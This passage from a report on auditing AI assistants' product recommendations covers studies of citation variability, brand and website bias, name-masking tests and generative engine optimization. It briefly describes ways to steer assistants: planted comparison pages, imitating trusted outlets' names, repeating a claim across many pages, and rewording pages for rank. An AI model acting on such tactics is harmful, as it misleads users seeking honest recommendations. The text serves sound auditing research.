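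Identifying which vendor the assistant ranks first can take more runs. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same question put different items first 32% of the time. When one item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always identified it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader about half the time, and 25 runs did so only about 60% of the time. In close cases, an auditor should report how often each vendor came first instead of naming a winner.

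Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that switching to another assistant changed the answer more than asking the same one again. When they asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, and Perplexity never listed it. Switching country usually had much less effect, but it made a noticeable difference for about one question in six.

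### Comparing pages on the same website

Repeated runs show how often an assistant names a vendor or cites a page, but not why. To study why, Chen and Koudas followed two markets for 90 days, from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They asked 651 questions about American home internet and 55 about proposal software, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. They sent the questions daily, through APIs with web search enabled, to small models from OpenAI and Google and to Perplexity's Sonar.

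GEO firms often advise clients to add FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author details and structured data (labels that help a program interpret a page). Pages with these features do receive more citations. But popular websites also use them more: 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ block, against 23% on the least-cited quarter. Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages on the same website. Their model was

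y = α + βx + ε

where y is the logarithm of a page's citation count, α is a baseline for its website, x stands for the page's features, and ε is whatever remains. All pages on a website share the same α, so anything constant across the website, including its fame and its standing, drops out of the comparison.

| Feature | More citations, comparing across websites | More citations, comparing within a website |
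|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, but none in the second are. The features look effective because the websites that adopt them attract citations for other reasons, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. A page's wording did make a difference within websites. A title that matched users' questions better by one standard deviation was associated with 14.1% more citations, and a better-matching paragraph with 15.5% more.

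Differences between websites accounted for only 13% of the variation in home-internet citations, and the other 87% was between pages of the same website. Chen and Koudas estimate that about 10% of the variation was day-to-day chance, based on how closely a page's citations on odd days tracked those on even days. Most of the differences between pages were therefore repeatable, but the page features hardly explained them.

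### Replaying the search

To see whether retrieval could explain the rest, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions to the same OpenAI and Google models again, 13 times up to 7 October. For ChatGPT, the API returned the search queries and a ranked list of sources. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. All 22,315 cited addresses were on the lists, so the list seems to record what the search returned, unlike in the scraped data that Mehri and colleagues examined.

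Chen and Koudas then counted how often each page appeared on the lists and how often it reached the top five. These two counts explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website, with a 95% interval of 24% to 42%. All the page features together explained 2.8%. When they shuffled the retrieval counts among each website's pages as a check, the explained share fell to 0.05%.

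Replaying a question cannot recover the original search. Two replays on the same day shared 2.7% of their search queries and 15% of their cited pages. An auditor who replays a question a week later learns which pages the search tends to return, but not what the model read before it wrote the original answer. Jiang and colleagues found that over 40% of the URLs ChatGPT retrieved for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs. A page that appears in most replays is more likely to have influenced the original answer than one that appears once.

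### What "variation explained" means

It is tempting to read the 32% as the share of citations that retrieval causes, and the 2.8% as the share that content causes. The statistic behind both figures is

R² = 1 − (variance left after prediction) / (total variance)

The share of variation explained measures how well differences in one quantity predict differences in another. If ChatGPT retrieved every page of a website equally often, retrieval would explain none of the variation in how often it cites each page. Retrieval would still be necessary for every citation, because ChatGPT cites only pages that its search has returned.

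The two figures also overlap, because content affects which pages are retrieved. A page whose title matches the assistant's queries gets onto the list more often, so some of the title's influence counts towards the 32%. Both figures compare pages within a website, so neither measures the effect of the website's standing.

These numbers don't distinguish manipulation from honest publishing. A vendor can raise a page's retrieval count by planting a comparison written to match architects' questions, but a magazine that publishes an honest comparison also raises its page's count. Chen and Koudas did not sort the pages into honest and planted, so the 32% could come from a market full of planted pages or from one without any.

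The result also depends on which pages the researcher counts. In data from Google's AI Overviews, Mehri and colleagues attributed 77% of the variation in citations to whether a source entered the pool the answer drew on. They counted many sources that never entered the pool and so could not have been cited. Under a stricter definition, the share was 61% for the same answers.

### Citations drift over weeks

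Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the within-website citation pattern any two periods shared. Within a single period, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the pattern, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. The corresponding figures were 47% and 29% for Gemini, and 22% and zero for Perplexity.

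This is compatible with the small daily changes that Mehri and colleagues measured, because a pattern can look steady for six days and still be mostly different after two months. The replay, which was run after the collection ended, shows the same drift. It explained 42% of the variation in the last days' citations but only 14% in the first two weeks'.

An assistant's answers can drift without manipulation, because the search index changes and so does the way the assistant rewrites questions. Mehri and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot separate a change in the rewriting from other changes, because they never see all the queries. An auditor investigating a complaint in October about an answer from July therefore needs a record made in July. By October, the page responsible may have dropped out of the search results, and the pages that replaced it did not contribute to the original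 answer.

### What the model names without searching

To measure the model prior, Chen and Koudas switched off web search and asked the same models which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. They compared these lists with the searches and answers from the replay. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when the model had named it without searching, against 11% for other brands. Websites the model had named received 47% of ChatGPT's citations. When the researchers used the model's list for a different question, the figure was still 25%, so part of the overlap arises because the same websites recur throughout a market.

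When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, no cited page named it either in 46% of cases. Many of these mentions plausibly came from the model's training. With equal support from cited pages, the odds of a mention were 5.8 times as high for brands on the model's own list as for other brands. But ChatGPT cites only about 3 of the 26 pages it consults, and the name could have come from one of the others. The share of mentions that came from memory alone may therefore be much smaller than 46%.

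The figure also varies between assistants. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that about 13% of brand appearances had no match among the cited sources. The two studies used different methods, languages and markets, so the gap doesn't show that the Chinese systems rely less on memory.

An auditor can use the same probe on a single recommendation by asking the question 20 times with search off. If the vendor appears about as often as before, search results aren't needed to explain the mention. This does not fully clear the vendor of manipulation, because the model's training data may have included planted text. The probe also does not show that a familiar name changes the model's choice between equally good products, which Chen and Koudas tested separately by masking the names.

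### Well-known brands and little-known vendors

The two markets differ mainly in how much the model can produce from memory. The table gives the results for ChatGPT.

| Measure | Home internet | Proposal software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the model names a given company without searching | 61–72% for the large providers | 2–16% for the tracked vendors |
| Search queries that contain a brand the user did not name | 28% | 3% |
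| Citations of websites the model names without searching | 47% | 32% |
| Odds of a mention when a cited third-party page names the company | 4.2 times higher | 39.7 times higher |
| Within-website variation explained by retrieval | 32% | 30% |
| Within-website variation explained by page features | 2.8% | 10.0% |

A mention of a little-known vendor is more likely to come from a web page. Multiplying the odds of a mention (its probability divided by the probability of no mention) by 39.7 would raise a vendor's chance of being mentioned from 2% to about 45%. If a small maker of proposal software suddenly appears in ChatGPT's answers, the auditor should look first for a third-party page that names it and ask who wrote that page. For a national internet provider, the auditor may find dozens of pages that made no difference, so the probe without search is a better place to start.

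A vendor that one model rarely names can come up often in another's answers. Google's model named the same proposal-software vendors for 60% to 96% of the questions. The auditor therefore has to repeat the probe for each assistant.

The proposal-software results are also less certain. They rest on 55 questions and show no statistically significant difference between retrieval and page features. In both markets, the questions were meant for organisations that use the researchers' monitoring platform, and may not resemble what customers ask. The small API models may not behave like the larger models in the consumer products.

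### Tannenbaum's stage model

Tannenbaum used Aiso's own monitoring data to test the idea that a brand reaches an answer through match, exposure and selection, or through a prior. The main dataset contains 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models, covering 75 client projects between June and September 2026. None of the questions named the client. For each answer, Tannenbaum recorded whether the client's website was among the sources and whether the assistant had included the client's name in a search query.

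When the client's website was not among the sources and its name was not in a query, the GPT models mentioned the client in 2.8% of answers and Gemini in 3.8%. When the website was among the sources but the name was not in a query, the rates were 49.0% and 58.4%. When both were present, they were 91.4% and 100%. Across repeated runs of the same question for the same client, runs that cited the client's website also mentioned the client more often, by an average of 40 percentage points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. Lasting differences between famous and obscure clients, or between easy and hard questions, therefore can't explain this pattern.

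Causation could still run in the other direction, since a model may choose a vendor first and only then look up and cite its website. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the data do not show which happened first. Mehri and colleagues raise the related problem that a citation list may depend on both what the model read and the form of the answer it wrote. If so, analyzing only the cited sources can produce false associations that more data would not remove.

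Tannenbaum also fitted a model that predicts whether the next answer will mention the client. In simplified form it is

log-odds of a mention = a + b × (log-odds of past mentions) + c × E + d × F

Here E is 1 if the client's website is among the sources, and F is 1 if the client's name is in a search query. The full version also accounts for the type of question. The test used the latest 30% of the data and measured AUC, the probability that the model rates a random answer with a mention above a random answer without one. For GPT the AUC was 0.963, compared with 0.937 for past mentions alone and 0.880 for the current signs without the history. Gemini's results followed the same order.

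The strongest predictor of a mention was whether earlier answers to the same question had mentioned the client. Tannenbaum calls this history a prior, but it is broader than the model prior that Chen and Koudas probed. A vendor can have a long record of mentions because the model learned its name in training or because search keeps returning the same planted article.

A smaller test separates memory from search somewhat better. Tannenbaum asked an OpenAI model with web search available 16 questions, ten times each, and four of the questions never produced a citation. In those 40 answers, one competitor appeared 30 times, another appeared 28 times, and the client never appeared. Memory would explain this, though the model may have searched without showing it.

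Tannenbaum is Aiso's founder and chief executive, and the company has not released the raw data, so outsiders cannot refit the model. The paper does include results that are awkward for a seller of such services. For example, how well a client's best page matched the question barely predicted whether GPT cited the client's website (AUC 0.545, where guessing would score 0.5). To establish causes, Tannenbaum proposes saving the full record of each answer and then changing one stage at a time, such as by adding a third-party page while leaving the vendor's website unchanged.

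## Testing whether a familiar website or brand name changes the choice

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a proposal tool to an architect and cites a review in a well-known trade magazine. The auditor's records show that the search returned the review, and that the model also names the vendor with search switched off. The magazine's name, the vendor's name or the review itself could have influenced the choice. These influences are hard to separate because well-known magazines often publish good reviews and well-known vendors often make good products. To measure the effect of a name, the auditor has to change only the name and keep the rest of the text the same.

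### Masking, relabelling and rotating positions

Masking replaces a name with a neutral phrase such as "the website" or "Product A". If the model's choices then change by more than they do between identical runs, the name was influencing them. Masking probably understates the effect of a famous name, because the model can sometimes recognise the company from the remaining text. Chen and Koudas tested whether models could identify brands from masked descriptions. For well-known internet providers, ChatGPT's model was right 26% to 33% of the time and Gemini's 52% to 56%, against about 10% by chance. Neither model ever identified the small vendors of proposal software.

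Relabelling keeps a text the same but changes the name on it. In a small example from *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated shoppers gave a Neutrogena product 468 likes, which fell to 332 when the experimenters changed only the brand to the invented "Neutrovia". Because this swap removes a known name and adds an unknown one, it can't show whether the shoppers liked Neutrogena or distrusted a name they had never seen. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes a design that keeps a set of web pages fixed, attributes one of them to a better-known, less-known or invented brand, and counts how many positions that page gains or loses. It also varies the product's name separately from the brand's, since a product can be well known itself.

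Rotating the list controls for the effect of order. Chen and Koudas took 100 questions, found eight real sources for each, and showed them to the models in eight orders, so that each source appeared once in each position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Position made no measurable difference for Gemini's model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling shopping agents to ignore a product's position did not remove the effect, so an instruction can't replace rotation.

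An auditor can combine the three methods by masking or swapping the names and rotating the list each time. All three require control over the text the model reads, which usually means using an API with saved copies of the pages. The results may therefore not apply to the consumer product.

### Comparing websites in real search results

In an ordinary search, each website offers its own items, so an agent may select one website more often because its items are better. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by matching items on how well they met the request. They gave 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each model wrote its own search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could select any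 number of results but could not open the pages.

A separate language model, which was not shown the websites' names or addresses, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges about as well as the human judges agreed with each other. An Amazon result and a Walmart result for the same request formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements. The researchers then rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position, and compared whether the agent selected the Amazon item and the Walmart item when each was in the same position, such as third.

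Averaging these comparisons for each website would be misleading. A hotel site that mostly appears beside Facebook posts would win often even if agents treated it as nothing special. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors who have faced different opponents. It gives each website a rating β, with the average website at zero, and includes a term ν for ties, in which the agent selects both items or neither. The preference score of a website against the average one is

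τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

If a website has e^β = 2.25 and ν = 3, the weights are 2.25 for selecting only its item, 1 for selecting only the average website's item, and 3 × √2.25 = 4.5 for a tie. These add up to 7.75, so the probabilities are 29%, 13% and 58%. The score is the first probability minus the second, or 16 percentage points. One rating per website is a rough summary, however. Across pairs of websites, the model's predicted scores correlated with the observed scores at only 0.54 to 0.76.

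All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in every domain. Among the four most frequent websites in each domain, the median score was +15 points for those a model preferred and −18 for those it avoided. The models mostly agreed. All of them favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, though only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. They differed on Amazon, with scores from −6 for GPT-5.4 nano to +27 for Llama 4 Maverick.

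### When a worse item wins

Song and colleagues next paired items that met the same requirements, except that the better item met one more. They counted only the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one item. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent selected the worse item in a median of 68% of cases. When the websites were swapped, it did so in 2%. When both websites were neutral, the figure was 19%, which indicates roughly how often agents choose the worse item without a strong preference for either website.

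Models usually chose the worse item more often when the better one came from an avoided website than when the worse one came from a preferred website. For shopping requests, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse item 78% of the time when the better item came from an avoided website and the worse one from a neutral website. It chose the worse item 30% of the time when that item came from a preferred website and the better one from a neutral website.

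The judge counted a requirement as met only if the title or extract showed it. A Walmart listing that omits the colour therefore counts as worse than one that includes it, even if the shirt is the right colour, and an agent that guesses the colour correctly would be recorded as choosing the worse item. The results therefore do not mean that two-thirds of shoppers would get a worse product.

The avoided websites were also often not competing shops. Six of the 20 most frequent websites in the shopping searches were each avoided by most of the models that rated them: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. A shopper who wants to buy a rug has good reason to prefer a retailer's listing to a video about the rug, so some of the 68% may reflect a sensible judgement about the type of page. The contrast with 2% is still too large to ignore, but this makes it weaker evidence of unfairness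 between shops.

### Hiding and swapping the address

Matched items can still differ in ways the judge did not score, such as how clearly the text is written. Song and colleagues therefore gave 11 of the models the same result lists again, with the web addresses removed and the websites' names masked. Restoring both raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided websites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the address alone produced more than 80% of this increase in the gap between preferred and avoided websites. Since typical scores on frequent websites were around 15 to 18 points, the addresses and names probably account for only part of the preference, and the rest comes from the items themselves.

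Swapping the website addresses of two items had larger effects. The researchers matched items from preferred websites with items from avoided ones. They showed each pair in both orders, with the real addresses and with the addresses swapped, and the model had to choose one item. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the item with the preferred address 63% of the time, 27 points more often than the item with the avoided address. Across models, the difference in shopping ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was smaller for academic papers (9 to 21 points) and for accommodation (3 to 24 points), where it was not statistically significant for three models.

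The swap shows that the address itself changes choices, since the text and the positions balance out. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to ordinary use, because a model that must pick one of two equally good items has little besides the address to go on, whereas an agent in a normal search can select both.

### Where the preference may come from

Song and colleagues propose two origins for agents' preference for certain websites. One is a shortcut learned in training. In the study's searches, the websites that agents preferred also tended to have items that met more requirements, with a correlation of 0.78 in shopping. A model that saw a similar pattern in training could learn to pick the website instead of checking the item.

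To test whether training can create a preference for a website, researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented websites such as Kelto and Varnis. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. When one website's label was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that website 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. They chose it 25% to 29% of the time when its label had been on the better product in 20% of the pairs, and about half the time after an even split. Balanced training also removed a mild existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The experiment shows that training can create such a preference, but not that it created the ones in commercial models, whose training data are not public.

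The other proposed explanation is that models use a website's name to fill in missing information. When a user asked for a Star Wars shirt under $50 and neither of two listings gave a price, the model picked the one at Walmart, reasoning that Walmart's prices are usually low. For another request, it chose a rug at Home Depot over one on eBay, partly because Home Depot was more likely to show a clear price. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the same suitable price to both items. The preferred website's share of choices fell in all five models they tested. It dropped from 88% to 59% for Tulu 3 8B, but only from 96% to 94% for Qwen3.5 27B. Missing prices can therefore explain most of Tulu's preference but almost none of Qwen's. Qwen may have been filling in other details that the extracts left out, such as delivery or returns, or it may favour the name itself. Some changes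 to the model's instructions also weakened the preference.

### How rational are the preferences?

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product descriptions with the same meaning but different source names, and asked which item in each pair was better. The sources included 70 online shops from eight regions. Larger models had stronger preferences between sources than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

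Some of these preferences varied sensibly with the subject, so they were not just a fixed preference for famous names. Models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery comparisons.

Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. For academic journals they used the H5-index, the largest number h such that h articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. All the models favoured journals with higher values. For news outlets, some models preferred sources with more social media followers, while others preferred sources with fewer. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the text gave the year it was founded or the number of years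 since, although both contain the same information.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will choose, so an auditor should test its actual choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles.

The preferences also don't simply follow how often a name appears. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for news outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". CNN and the BBC ranked high even though they appeared less often than Fox News, which ranked low. How the training text described an outlet may matter more than how often it mentioned the outlet, though the researchers did not identify the cause. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different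 preferences.

The form of a name can also change the result. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the full name, but in only 53% when it was given the handle @apfactcheck. An auditor who relabels a page should therefore use the form the assistant would receive, which in search results is usually the web address. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest publisher could imitate a trusted outlet's name or address to benefit from its reputation.

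The effect also appeared with real articles. For 3,855 news events, models chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning report. When the outlets' names were swapped, the models' choices shifted with the names, and they chose right-leaning reports more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. In a test with Amazon sellers, which are mostly little-known, the models relied on ratings, price and delivery instead, but weighted these factors differently from one another.

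### Brand names on identical facts

In one experiment, Chen and Koudas tested whether a model's ranking of products changes with the name of the website that published the information or the name of the brand it describes. They built 60 sets of material, each with a real question, five products and one outside excerpt about each product. The product descriptions had the same seven fields and similar lengths. They showed or masked the brands' and the publishers' names independently and asked for a ranking, collecting 1,920 answers.

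Since three products always fill the top three places, revealing the names cannot help every brand. Chen and Koudas therefore measured how much each product's rate of reaching the top three changed in either direction, and compared this with the change between two identical prompts. In this experiment, brand names mattered much more than publishers' names. Revealing brand names changed the rates 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. For publishers' names, the figures were 1.3 and 1.6.

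A familiar name was sometimes a disadvantage. ChatGPT's model put the cable company Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was shown. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small vendor of proposal software, gained 16. The questions about internet service often concerned fibre, so the model may have ranked Spectrum lower because it associates the company with cable. The effect of showing a name reflects the model's good or bad associations with the brand as well as its recognition of the name.

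In another version, the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini, the largest gap was 18 percentage points. These gaps are strong evidence of bias because the models had been told that the names were irrelevant.

### Why a name can decide every tie

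*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested a more extreme contrast between known and unknown brands. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini (an older OpenAI model), Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, compared with the roughly 10% it would have won if the name had made no difference.

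Real brands lost this advantage when an invented brand had clearly better specifications, and the models then chose the real brand only about 3% of the time. Chu and Hou also varied how much better the invented brand was. When the specifications were identical, the models chose the invented brand in about 4% to 6% of two-way comparisons. With the smallest improvement tested, they chose it in 64% to 80%, depending on whether the improvement was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. By drawing a straight line between these results, Chu and Hou estimated that the models would choose the invented brand half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

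This threshold is an average across models that behaved very differently. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Claude usually chose the known brand even at larger rating advantages, which raised the invented brand's share only to about 43%. The threshold also varied by product. In a smaller test with everyday goods, it was about 0.07 of a star against Duracell batteries and 0.13 against Anker cables.

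All the rivals had invented names, so the models may have distrusted unknown brands as well as favouring known ones. Chu and Hou argue that strong distrust would have required a much larger advantage to overcome. Their argument is reasonable, but slight distrust would produce the same results. A test with several real brands, some better known than others, would separate the two explanations better.

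In another experiment with 14,395 trials, the researchers varied the brand, the product's position in the list and the quality of its specifications. The specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and the brand only 1.2%. The average ranks show how the brand could matter so little overall even though a known brand won every tie.

| Product's specifications | Known brand's average rank | Invented brand's average rank |
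|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Moving from high to low specifications drops a product about nine places, whatever its name. The name makes a large difference only in the middle row, where it shifts the product about four places. The share of variance explained is an average over all the rows, including two in which the name could hardly affect the ranking.

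Like the share of citations that retrieval explained, the 1.2% depends on which cases the researchers included. Suppose 90 of 100 shoppers choose between products that differ clearly and ten choose between equally good ones. If the famous name wins every tie, it decides only 10% of the choices, but an unknown company with an equally good product always loses.

A known brand gains nothing from this if the search does not return its page. Chu and Hou added a simple retrieval step that ranked the ten products by how closely their descriptions matched the user's question. The known brand ranked 8.5 on average. The model never recommended it when given only the top five products, but always did when given all ten and no rival used persuasive wording.

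### Complete facts and incomplete search results

Chu and Hou found that models usually chose an option with a small advantage over one with a famous name, while Song and colleagues found that models often chose an item from a website they preferred over a better item. The models had different information in the two studies, so the results are less contradictory than they seem.

| | Song and colleagues | Chen and Koudas | Chu and Hou |
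|---|---|---|---|
| Name tested | Website that hosts the item | Brand, and publisher of an excerpt | Known brand against invented brands |
| What the model read | Search extracts, often without a price | Product descriptions with the same fields | Price, rating and reviews for every product |
| Effect between similar items | Swapping addresses shifted choices by 3 to 65 points | Brand names changed rankings 2.1 to 3.3 times as much as repetition | Known brand won every trial |
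| Effect against a better item | Preferred website won 68% of decisive cases against an avoided one | Not tested | Known brand won about 3% of cases |

In Chu and Hou's lists, a model could see that one product had 4.6 stars and another 4.5, on the same scale and with no information missing. Search extracts rarely allow such a direct comparison. One listing includes the fabric and another the size, neither includes a price, and the model has to infer the rest. A familiar website's name is then one of the few clues it has. Two findings support this explanation: the preference fell when Song and colleagues supplied the price, and models used ratings and price in Khan and colleagues' test with Amazon sellers.

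Missing facts are probably not the only reason. Song and colleagues studied websites, including social media platforms that a shopper might avoid for good reason, whereas Chu and Hou studied brands. The studies also used different models, and Claude's preference for known brands and Qwen's small response to an added price show that some models keep favoring a familiar name even when the facts are complete. Nobody has yet tested the same models on the same products while varying only the amount of information, which would show how much missing facts matter.

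For the architect's question, the auditor should expect something closer to search extracts than to a table of specifications, because vendors of proposal software describe their products in different terms and many don't publish prices. A name familiar to the model could therefore have a large effect.

### When a name is reasonable evidence

People also rely on names, often sensibly. Suppose a user wants a shirt for less than $50, and 90% of the shirts that otherwise fit the request are within that budget at Walmart, compared with 60% on eBay. If neither listing shows a price, choosing Walmart gives the user a better chance of staying within budget. If both listings show a price of $40, the store's name no longer helps predict this. A model that still favours Walmart is showing bias unless there is another reason for the choice, such as easier returns.

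Relying on a name is easiest to defend when the name stands in for a missing fact and what it suggests is both accurate and relevant to the question. The models' preference for a medical journal on medical topics meets these conditions fairly well, but their preference for one randomly assigned brand name over another does not. Many cases fall in between, and an experiment on names alone can't settle them because someone also has to check whether what the name suggests is true. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

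Even an accurate association with a website's name can lead a model to count the same evidence twice. If a website's items usually meet more of the user's requirements, its name helps predict whether an unseen item will meet them. But if the extract shows that an item fails a requirement, the item still fails it, however good the website's average is.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models, when faced with conflicting claims, preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference. Several independent reports can reasonably outweigh one respected source, but copies of one report add no new evidence. Someone promoting a product could exploit this weakness by publishing the same claim many times.

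An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a single recommendation. The auditor first identifies facts missing from the retrieved pages, such as the price or whether the software works for small firms, and adds them for every vendor in the test. The auditor then swaps the vendors' names, rotates the list and runs the question again. If the recommendation follows the facts, the model was probably inferring those facts from the name before. If it still follows the name, the model has a preference that the facts do not justify. That preference is a flaw in the assistant, but it is manipulation under the definition used here only if somebody created it with planted content or hidden instructions.

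## Testing whether rewording a page changes the choice

If an assistant keeps choosing the same page after the auditor has swapped the vendors' names, it may be responding to the page's text. The page might state the price more clearly than rival pages, or cite a study that doesn't exist. To measure the effect of wording, the auditor rewords that page, keeps the question, the product and the rival pages fixed, and asks the assistant to choose again.

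### The paired test

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, ran this test on shopping listings. They adapted 13,746 requests for durable goods from posts on a Reddit forum and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they picked one listing at random, had a language model reword it, and had another model rank all ten listings before and after. The score for each listing is

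rank improvement = r_before − r_after

Rank 1 is the top, so a listing that moves from sixth to fourth scores +2. The rewriting model had no access to the requests, because a real seller can't know what future customers will ask.

The test compares each listing with a reworded version of itself, so product quality and brand fame cancel out. Comparisons between different pages don't control for these factors, which is why the FAQ blocks that Chen and Koudas studied looked more effective than they were.

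An auditor should also run the original wording a second time, because ranks change between identical runs. When Bagga and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with different random settings, the averages changed by up to 0.17 of a place. The page has to stay at the same position in the list for both wordings, or rotate through every position with each. If the assistant gives a single recommendation instead of a ranking, the auditor can count mentions, but 20 runs of each wording will reveal only large effects.

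### The 2023 study and its 40% gain

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave generative engine optimization its name. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and the text of the top five Google results, then had a language model rewrite one randomly chosen result in one of nine ways. Their main measure was the page's share of the answer, with more weight on early sentences:

visibility = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ Σ |s|

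The top sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and the bottom sum covers every sentence in the answer. Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer and n is the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each. A page cited only in the first sentence scores 20 × e^(−1/4) ÷ 80, or 0.19, and a page cited only in the last scores 0.09. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the sources in each answer had the same total score.

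Unmodified pages scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. Adding statistics raised the score to 25.2, and improving the fluency of the text raised it to 24.7. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO technique, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, a gain of about a fifth.

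A 41% gain in this measure means that more of the answer's text cited the page, not that the model recommended anything 41% more often. The page was already one of five the model had been given. An answer could quote a vendor's page at length and still recommend a competitor. Researchers now use "visibility" for at least nine distinct quantities, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. An auditor who reads that a method "improves visibility" should therefore check whether that means more words, an earlier citation or a better rank.

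### Later tests found much smaller effects

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) retested most of these rewriting methods on a wider range of material and added two of their own. They used more than 1,900 questions. About 60% were requests for products, games or books, and the rest were about news, debates and general facts. They measured whether the model cited the reworded page earlier than it had cited the original.

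Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject that were counted produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method put a summary written for language models at the top of the page. For retail products, it moved pages up an average of 0.36 places, but 61% of pages stayed where they were and 13% fell. Adding statistics, one of the most successful methods in 2023, moved pages down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates.

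When Puerto and colleagues moved a retail product to the top of the list given to GPT-4o mini, without changing a word, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier on average. This effect was more than seven times that of the best rewording, so a wording test that lets positions vary can easily measure the effect of position instead.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2023 study to that study's measure, since a page can receive more words in an answer without being cited earlier. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two studies also used different models and questions. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the earlier study's position-adjusted scores support their finding. This is less convincing, because those scores rose almost as much as the plain word counts. But the adjusted score can also rise when the model cites a page in more sentences, so a higher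 score doesn't show whether the page was cited earlier.

Bagga and colleagues found similar results with newer models. They wrote fifteen sets of rewriting instructions based on common GEO advice and had GPT-4.1 apply them. Five models then ranked the listings: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only four of the fifteen sets moved listings up on average, the best by 0.14 of a place. An authoritative tone moved a listing down 1.40 places with GPT-5. Advertising language lowered listings by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the model.

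The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise each set of instructions based on the rankings that set produced. Most sets improved, but the best revised set still gained only about 0.3 of a place across the five models. The fifteen sets started out very different but ended up with much the same advice: keep the facts accurate, use the words a buyer would use, and make the text easy to scan.

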